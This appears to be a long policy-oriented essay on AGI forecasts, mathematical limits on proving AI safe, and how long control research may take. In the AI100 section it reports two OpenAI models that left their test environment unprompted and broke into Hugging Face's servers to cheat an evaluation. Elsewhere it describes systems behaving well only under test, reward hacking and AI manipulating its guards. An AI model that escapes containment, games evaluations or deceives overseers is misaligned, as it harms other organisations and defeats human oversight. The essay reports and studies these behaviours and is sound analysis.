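Two forecasts in the 2023 survey that AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) contradict each other. The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for their being able to do every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

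AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are therefore about what is feasible. Neither requires employers to have put the machines to work, though readers sometimes explain the gap by supposing that full automation does.

AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, chosen at random, so no individual researcher had to hold both views. The groups should have been similar, so the wording and the surrounding questions probably caused the difference. Before answering, those asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made the obstacles more vivid. People asked about "every task" may think of the kinds of task that AI already does. Nobody has shown which explanation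 is right.

The difference is much smaller for early dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of machines doing every occupation by 2037. The later dates also depend more on the fitted curves. Some researchers estimate how likely the milestone is within a fixed number of years, such as twenty, while others name the year in which its chance reaches a fixed probability, such as 50%. The fixed-years question tends to produce later dates and provides little direct evidence about a date as distant as 2116, which comes from extending the curves.

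Wording also affected answers about danger. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Advocates on either side can therefore quote this survey accurately while choosing the figure that suits their case.

The gap between 2047 and 2116 suggests that most researchers have no settled view of when general AI will arrive. They publish papers on particular methods, and few of them have had a reason to work out a date. Taking the midpoint does not solve the problem, because there is no reason to think one date is too early by as much as the other is too late.

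### Who answers

When only 15% of researchers reply to a survey, the other 85% could have quite different views. Suppose half of those who replied expect a milestone by 2047, but only 30% of the others do. The true share among all the researchers is then 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the group tries to prevent bias in its expert surveys. Its invitations hide the topic so that people who worry about general AI are not especially likely to accept, and it offers payment and sends many reminders. It also asks test respondents to think aloud while they answer, to learn how they interpret the questions. In 2023, most of the groups it compared replied at similar rates. These checks make a large bias less likely but can't rule it out, because AI Impacts does not know the opinions of people who never answered.

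Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent optimists, who are more likely to enter a field in the first place. Results also depend on where respondents come from. In the 2016 survey, respondents from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. A different mix of the two groups would have produced a different date.

An older poll shows a smaller difference of the same kind. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About 65% of participants at a conference on general AI replied, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2040. Only 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers replied, and their median was 2050. The poll ran in 2012 and 2013, so these opinions are twelve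 or thirteen years older than the 2025 posting.

Some surveys leave out dates. In one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect general AI by 2047, if they think somebody will find a better method by then, so the result doesn't show that respondents think general AI is far off, though people often cite it as evidence that it is. The answer also depends on what counts as scaling existing systems. Some people would include training models to reason step by step, and others would call that a new method.

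### Panels and individual forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute goes back to the same panel of experts again and again, so that it can see people change their minds. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have done unusually well at predicting other events, mostly in geopolitics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute set a demanding threshold for general AI:

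- Somebody sells the system commercially.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast whether most of its own members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming they do agree, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

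News reports can easily turn this into "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. To remove it, multiply each conditional chance by 80%:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%;
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%;
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2058. This is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The wording also adds some uncertainty, because a footnote to the same post describes the threshold as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

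Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. In early 2025, its estimate for the arrival of the first general AI system was July 2032, eighteen years before the panel's conditional median. But to count as general under the question's rules, a system must pass a list of tests, one of which requires a robot to assemble a model car. A system that could do all office work might still fail that test, and one that passed every test could still be worse at accounting than a good accountant.

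The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in late 2025 that his own estimate was around 2030, with much uncertainty. In November 2026 he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He gave no probability, so the statement cannot be treated as a median estimate. An intelligence explosion is also different from the arrival of general AI, since AI systems might automate AI research before they can do nearly all other cognitive work.

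### Why the dates cannot be averaged

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date asked | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2012–2013 | Science continues undisrupted | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Autumn 2023 | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
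| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply | Autumn 2023 | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a fixed list of tests | Early 2025 | None | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats the 90th percentile in non-physical work, by majority vote of the panel | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
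| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | November 2026 | None; no probability given | 2027 |

The average of these six dates, taking 2045 for Müller and Bostrom, is about 2053. Leaving out the question about occupations moves the average 13 years earlier, to 2040. Neither average is the date of any event the forecasters had in mind.

The conditions in a survey question matter as much as the definitions. "If science continues undisrupted" means respondents should ignore wars, bans and economic collapse, so a disaster or a treaty could delay general AI without making the researchers' forecasts wrong.

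Even forecasts of exactly the same event can give different results depending on how they are averaged. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance by 2040, with a median of 2032, and another gives a 10% chance by 2040, with a median of 2100. Averaging their medians gives 2066, but averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040, and so a combined median of 2040. The average probability is more useful for deciding whether a law must be in force by 2040, because it preserves the chance of an early arrival.

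Forecasters also learn from each other and from the same evidence. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small group whose premises are disputed, and attributes much of their recent alarm to METR's report on Anthropic. If ten of them moved their predicted dates earlier after reading it, those ten changes would still count as one piece of evidence. The panel's 80% falls within the 56% to 83% range that a legislator gets by adjusting the starting probability for recent progress. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is no reason to raise the estimate again, since the experts had already seen much of the same progress.

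A better method is to choose the definition of general AI most relevant to the decision, find forecasts that use a similar definition, and convert each to a probability by the same year. For 2050, the probability is a little over 50% on the AI Impacts question about tasks, 40% according to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and perhaps 20% on the question about occupations. Although this range is wide, it is much more useful to a legislator making plans than an average date of 2053.

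### Three panels of the hundred-year study

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) collects expert opinion through panels, which publish agreed judgements in prose, mostly without probabilities. Every five years a standing committee recruits a new panel to write a report, and since 2021 the panels have answered a set of standing questions. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz traces AI100 to a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009 and found its questions too large for a single study. He proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

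The first panel, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, reported in 2016. It considered life in a typical North American city in 2030 and found no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

The second panel, which had 17 members, addressed general AI directly in 2021. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* classes all the AI applications of the time as narrow. It judges that AI was still very far from human common sense, including the ability to understand causes and see analogies, and might never acquire it without a closer connection to the physical world. The panel called transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, a promising tool for more general AI. But its main example of what they could do, fourteen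 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was the grammar checker in Google Docs. The panel listed treating AI as a cure for every problem, when it is only a tool, among the most pressing dangers.

The third panel published its report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its main conclusions, including that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (Infobae, 2026) describes an example from July, when two OpenAI models, without being told to, left their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to try to cheat in an evaluation.

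The panels' wording changed from "no cause for concern" to "now emerging" in ten years. The panels had almost entirely different members, although Toby Walsh served on both the second and the third, so the change does not measure how far any expert's opinion moved. A committee that has to agree on a text may also leave out its members' more extreme views. Events are better evidence of change. In 2016 no AI system could have broken into a company's servers without instructions, so the third panel could report something the first could only have speculated about.

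The third panel concedes that few people foresaw the present state of AI even five years ago, and expects the next five years to be as surprising if the pace continues. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, asks why even the field's insiders underestimated how much scaling would achieve. This is a reason for caution about the panel's view, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, that scaling is now running short of new, high-quality data and affordable compute. The panel may be right this time, since limits on data and money are easier to measure than the abilities of future models. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to replace scaling as the source of progress.

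### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on general AI, but forecasters have records on smaller questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had stretched their six-month predictions to between six and eighteen months would have done well.

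When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its expert survey in April 2026, the longest task that any model had completed with 80% success, on METR's measure, took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months had already happened. The result was still only about half the 6 hours that Todd had estimated for the same model, so the earlier projections at 80% success should be later by roughly one doubling, or four to seven months.

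They were also cautious about the next step. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings, or six to ten months at the measured rates. The experts either expected the trend to slow sharply or gave it little weight.

Experts also disagree about events that are easy to define. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. According to Mondaq's *Special Edition*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof survives review,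 a legislator should raise the odds that the optimists are the better forecasters by a factor of 2.7, because they considered the event 2.7 times as likely as the others did. It would take several results like this to establish who is reliable.

Forecasts have erred in both directions. The famous ones from before 1970 were decades too early. If Naam is right about real research work, the more recent *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast, although he grants that forecasters of this school have often been remarkably accurate. Constantin quotes the third AI100 panel's verdict that AI "is not yet paying its way", and the panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how quickly AI will improve on benchmarks while overestimating how quickly it will affect the economy.

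A track record on benchmarks is of limited use in correcting a forecast of general AI. Experts underestimated recent benchmark results, so it is reasonable to expect the next results somewhat earlier than they do. But this doesn't justify taking ten years off their date for general AI, which also depends on messy work, cost and the skills that improve most slowly. Todd's comparison provides much less evidence about those. To learn whom to trust on these questions, someone could ask forecasters for predictions that can be checked within a year or two, such as how much paid work AI will complete without correction, and record how accurate they were.

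## Checking what mathematical proofs say about control

Forecasts of general AI estimate how long it will take to create. Some researchers argue that no amount of time would be enough to learn how to fully control an AI system more capable than people. If they are right, control research cannot succeed and the only protection is never to build such a system. Their best-known arguments rest on theorems about using one computer program to analyze another. The theorems are sound, but what they imply about AI is disputed.

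### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Running a program can show that it finishes, but not that it runs for ever, because a program still going after a year might stop tomorrow. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have wondered whether one does since 1742.

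In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. In modern terms, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a tool, H, always finishes and always predicts correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Write a program, D, that takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when its input is its own code. If the prediction is "halts", D runs for ever. If the prediction is "runs for ever", D halts.
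3. Run D on its own code.
4. If H predicts that D halts, D runs for ever. If H predicts that D runs for ever, D halts. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if some procedure finishes with the correct answer in every case. Halting is undecidable because no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Some programs are still easy to predict, such as one that prints a single word and then stops.

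In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on features of its code such as its length, and if some programs have it and others lack it. Ever printing the letter X is one such property. For any program T and input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I without printing anything and then prints X. The new program prints X only if T halts on I, so a procedure that could always predict whether a program prints X would also solve the halting problem.

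### The proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, put harm in the place of the letter X:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm correctly predicts, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Build a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that is known to harm people.
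3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts, and otherwise never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Harm could therefore be used to predict whether T halts. Nothing can do that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

They define containing a system as running it only when it will do no harm, which requires the procedure they have just ruled out. To apply this to superintelligence, they also assume that such a system could simulate any other program and that its input, the state of the world, could be arbitrarily complex.

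*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct version, closer to Turing's own proof. In this version, a program contains both the safety checker and a copy of its own code. The program runs the checker on itself, then does something harmful if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it.

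The checker is wrong in both cases, but rejecting this program is the less serious mistake, because the only loss is a harmless program. The proof therefore leaves room for a cautious checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that such a checker will always reject some harmless programs. Making the checker more intelligent does not remove this limit, because a superintelligent checker would still be an ordinary program. Even an imaginary machine that could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs could not solve it for machines like itself.

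### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the 2015 review of AGI risk with Sotala, argues that undecidability is only one of many obstacles. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks whether people could have both control and safety with 100% certainty. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who tells it to stop:

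- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for orders. It takes the passenger to the gym because it has worked out that exercise would do them good.

He uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. An AI ordered to disobey cannot carry out the order, because carrying it out would be obeying. He also argues against delegated control, on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser is useful only if its values are better than people's. Its values would therefore differ from theirs, and it would end up imposing its values on people or replacing them. He regards the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety.

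The paradox of the order "Disobey!" proves that no system or person can carry out every order that people can put into words. Reliable control doesn't require this, since people can still correct and stop an AI that responds to "Disobey!" by asking what they mean. The argument about delegated control is a judgement. Patients can refuse treatment even though their doctors know better, and whether people could also refuse a superintelligence is an important question that logic doesn't settle.

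Yampolskiy also uses theorems from other fields. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby showed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He infers that people cannot control a superintelligence, because they cannot model it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulation, and stopping a system can take much less. A night watchman can cut the power to a factory without understanding the machines. A superintelligence might prevent anyone from reaching the switch, but the theorem does not cover that.

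His conclusion also depends on his view of acceptable risk, which is that a system less than 100% safe is not safe enough when human survival is at stake. A legislator could reasonably reject that standard, since a 1% chance of catastrophe is much better than a 50% chance. His claim that misaligned AI is almost guaranteed without an effective safety programme is a forecast.

He has a stronger point when he complains that nobody has proved that control is possible either. The optimists he quotes mostly give opinions. One of them, Baumann, puts the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80%, while another writer gives humanity about a 1% chance of solving the problem within twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about the problem if people had 200 years and could fail without penalty, which suggests that he considers lack of time a bigger obstacle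 than logic.

### Programs designed to be checked

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can prove properties of a particular program even though no procedure works for all programs. They have done this for an operating system, and they can write code to make such proofs easier.

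Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence able to run any program could not be restricted in this way and still help with problems like epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that a system can be very capable without running arbitrary programs. People with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but they have reasons for the ones they choose, and designers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

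The logic is convincing, but this is harder to achieve in practice because today's AI agents routinely write and run new programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) finds that the safety of agents that use tools is decidable only under a set of constraints, and that removing any one of them makes it undecidable. One possible constraint is to examine only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, but this misses programs that do harm later. Designers who want proofs of safety may therefore have to give up some of what makes agents useful.

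*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues by claiming that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in unpredictable ways. Some things about an unpredictable system are still certain. A computer can run any program, but no program can make it draw more current than its fuse allows. Limits imposed from outside work even when nobody can predict what the system will do, as long as it can't get round them. That condition is hard to meet. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence that even an AI that only answers questions could manipulate the people guarding it.

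### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. Without new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᴹ steps and then repeat itself for ever, so in principle someone could discover everything it will do by watching for long enough. This is impractical even for a computer with one million bits of memory, far less than a phone has, because it has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible states, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Testing a neural network on every possible input is also impractical, because an input of 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

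Checking a program with finite memory is therefore possible in principle, but impractical if the checker has to try every case. However, a proof can cover many cases at once. For example, we can prove that an adding program works without testing it on every pair of numbers.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that AGI safety cannot be verified in general, even if systems have finite memory. He accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case this would take too much computation to be practical. He uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no procedure can recognise every statement that holds for all finite systems. He also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after it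 next modifies itself. He concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting safety certificate.

The conclusion goes further than the proof, for the same reason as before. No algorithm can work for every self-modifying system, but a developer could build one system that accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety. Another option is to certify each new version before anyone uses it. The result is still useful to a legislator because it shows that a certificate should apply to one version of a system and lapse when the system changes. If certification takes three months and a system could improve itself every week, somebody has to delay the improvements until they are certified.

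The time a check covers can be limited in the same way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no verifier can decide, for every agent that accepts correction, whether it will stay safe forever. The check becomes efficient if the verifier only has to look a fixed number of steps ahead. Inspectors could periodically renew a certificate based on this check, but it would not cover a plan whose harm appears only after the certified period.

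### Accepting a small probability of failure

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a checker could, at best, have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. They also point out that people use phones every day although nobody can prove that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. In Yuan's (2021) report on the theorem, Alfonseca doubted that general AI could be fully controlled either, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but laws, locks and supervision keep the danger from most people low enough for others to live with. A superintelligence might be much harder to supervise, so the comparison supports accepting some risk but doesn't show how small that risk could be.

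Engineering has often reduced risk without eliminating it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

A limit on the probability of failure means little unless it specifies the time period and the number of systems it covers. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 9.5% over a century. A thousand independent systems, each with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, create the same 9.5% risk in that one year. A legislator who sets a limit for each system should therefore also decide how much total risk to allow.

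Testing alone can rarely establish such low failure rates. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a system that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want guarantees based on a mathematical model as well as on tests.

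### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

This assumes that someone can define harm formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once or definitions for particular settings. They also require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the danger where it is uncertain.

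The second assumption limits how strong the guarantee can be. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof guarantees only that the total risk is below about 1%. Halving the chance of such an omission would halve that limit, while improving the verifier would hardly change it. We may be able to build a good enough model for an AI that controls a chemical plant. For an AI that negotiates with governments, the model would have to predict how people respond, and nobody knows how to build a model that does this.

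### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI and propose building systems that are verifiable from the start. Developers would begin with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They would also force the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Standard neural networks do a fixed amount of computation for each output, so they always halt. An agent that runs such a network in a loop might never halt unless the loop also has a limit.

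If a system always halts, a filter can examine each output before it takes effect and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The undecidability proofs don't apply to this filter because it judges an output that already exists rather than predicting what the system will do.

The proposal assumes a computable judge, a program that can correctly decide whether any output is acceptable in its context. Melo and colleagues regard defining this judge as the main practical difficulty. They do not require a separate world model, but the judge would need to include much of the same information, because whether an email or a piece of code is harmful depends on what happens after someone receives it. Several outputs that each look harmless could also be harmful together.

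A forced stop doesn't make a system safe either, since the system could do serious damage before it stops. It makes safety decidable, but there may still be far too much to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the 2024 preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues, suggests that checking about 2⁸⁰ states is tractable. Even at one operation per state, that would take roughly 10²⁴ operations, about four times as many as were used to train GPT-3. The preprint also proposes limiting the system to about 32 final states, so that human specialists can examine each one. A system this restricted might control a machine, but it is hard to see how it could do nearly all cognitive work.

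### The cost of agreement

Both proposals require people to say what they want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, first circulated in 2025, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication that takes. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, must approximately agree on M objectives, so that their remaining disagreement is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. He proves that once M or N is large enough, the agents need a minimum amount of communication, however rational they are and however much computing power they have.

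As a rough illustration, a million people who each had to send one message per objective would send a billion messages for 1,000 objectives but only five million for five. This is a reason to seek agreement first on a few objectives, such as accepting correction and shutdown, rather than on everything people value.

Nayebi's second result is that if a system might face a large number of situations and developers can sample only some of them, reward hacking is inevitable in some situations, meaning the system will score well in ways its designers did not intend. For example, if a dangerous situation occurs once in ten million uses, a million random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, but a system used a billion times will meet it about a hundred times. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations where failure would do the most damage.

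He assumes that the objectives can be stated and the situations can be described in advance. If either assumption fails, agreement could be harder than he calculates. But the theorem is about how hard it is to reach agreement, and that difficulty does not make control impossible. People might also be able to stop a system without agreeing with it about anything else.

### Which guarantees remain possible

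| Guarantee | Status |
|---|---|
| One procedure that correctly separates all safe programs from all harmful ones | Excluded |
| Fixed rules that approve every safe program and no harmful one | Excluded |
| Obedience to every order that people can phrase | Excluded, but reliable control does not need it |
| One test of whether any system will stay safe after modifying itself | Excluded |
| Proof that a particular system meets a written specification, given a model of the world | Open, and already achieved for some software |
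| Proof that a suitably designed system is safe for a limited period | Open |
| Filters, restricted permissions and forced stops | Open, if the system cannot get round them |
| A limit on the probability of failure | Open, but no stronger than the model and tests behind it |

A proof about one program also does not cover altered copies of it. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that somebody could copy a verified AI, remove its safeguards and distribute the result.

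Legislators can therefore reject the claim that mathematics makes it impossible to control general AI this century. They should be equally suspicious of a developer who claims to have proved a system safe without stating the specification, the model of the world and the period the proof covers. The guarantees that are still open depend mainly on whether researchers can define harm, model its causes and build useful systems that people can check. No theorem shows that they will fail, or how many years they will need.

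## Estimating how long control research will take

The time to control, R, is harder to estimate than the time to creation, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as success, cannot easily check whether they have achieved it, and must experiment on systems weaker than the ones they worry about.

### Why control is harder to date

It is harder to test whether AI can be controlled than whether general AI has been built. People disagree about the threshold for both, but anyone can give a system an accountant's work and see whether it does it, while a control method can seem to work for years and then fail on a more capable system. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) proposed that researchers will have solved the problem when their evidence and arguments convince the machine learning and safety community. That is a reasonable standard, but the community could be wrong,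 or might never agree. Estimates also depend on which system is to be controlled. The next model, the first general AI and a superintelligence pose three different problems, and someone could sensibly expect it to take two years to learn to control the next model and fifty to learn to control a superintelligence.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why success in alignment research is hard to verify. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark, change something and try again. Alignment researchers can't release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm. They have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and then judge from the results how the system would behave in real use. Experts often get such judgements wrong. Most nineteenth-century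 physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Physicists were able to correct their mistake, but people who wrongly judged a very capable AI system to be safe might not get the chance.

People can also make errors when they combine the evidence. Suppose they start with even odds that a system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and ten studies each halve those odds. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The probability is then about 5%, fifty times as high, even if every study was carried out correctly.

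Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to notice. Many plans for control therefore proceed in stages, with each generation of AI helping people to align a slightly more capable one. Errors can build up. If each stage has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that the first ten all go well is only about 60%.

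### Serial and parallel research

Adding researchers shortens some kinds of research much more than others. A thousand people can look for different ways a model misbehaves at the same time, but serial research consists of steps that must follow one another. For example, nobody can design a test for a kind of deception before somebody has thought of it, or study how a training method affects a stronger model before that model exists.

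If the serial steps take S years and the remaining work takes W researcher-years, shared equally among n people, then the research takes roughly R = S + W/n years. The table uses invented numbers for control, with four serial steps of three years each, followed by 2,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide.

| Researchers | Years of serial steps | Years of divisible work | Time to control |
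|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| 600 | 12 | 3.3 | 15.3 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 |

Going from 100 researchers to 600 saves almost 17 years, but going from 1,200 to 10,000 saves only a year and a half. If people can do the divisible work while the serial steps are under way, about 170 researchers are enough, and adding more saves no time. A government that starts late therefore can't recover all of the lost time with a larger budget.

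Nobody knows S or W for control research, and much of the disagreement about R is about S. People who see control as engineering expect few serial steps, while those who think it needs new concepts expect many, since a concept usually has to come before the work that uses it. AI could shorten steps that are slow because people think slowly, but it would help less when the experiment itself takes a year.

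### OpenAI's four-year attempt

One organisation has set itself a public deadline. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The plan was roughly this:

1. Build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person, using other AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to evaluate.
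2. Check the system by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside it.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and find out whether the checks catch them.
4. Run the automated researcher on a very large scale and have it work on aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over the four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about 25 people remained. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team sometimes struggled for compute.

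OpenAI's Superalignment programme ended after less than a quarter of its planned four years, so its failure doesn't show that four years was too short. The deadline was a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI called it incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed. The programme does show that R depends on whether an organisation keeps funding the work when its products need the same chips.

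The promise was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect equal yearly amounts or most of the compute in the final year. The promise also covered a share of a fixed amount of compute, not of the company's growing total. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of what it had in July 2023 is 0.7% of what it has three years later. A funder or regulator who wants such a promise should ask for a share of current compute, a figure for each year and somebody outside the company to check it.

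OpenAI kept reorganising its safety work afterwards. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a successor group, Mission Alignment, which OpenAI set up in September 2024 and dissolved in February 2026. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke became the sixth senior safety leader to leave the company in two years. OpenAI then placed its safety teams under a vice-president for research and safety, so that they would influence decisions about models earlier. That may well be an improvement, but a group that lasts 17 months can't finish a three-year step in serial research unless someone else continues the work.

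In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, later moved to Anthropic, where researchers took up the same problem.

### How many people and how much money

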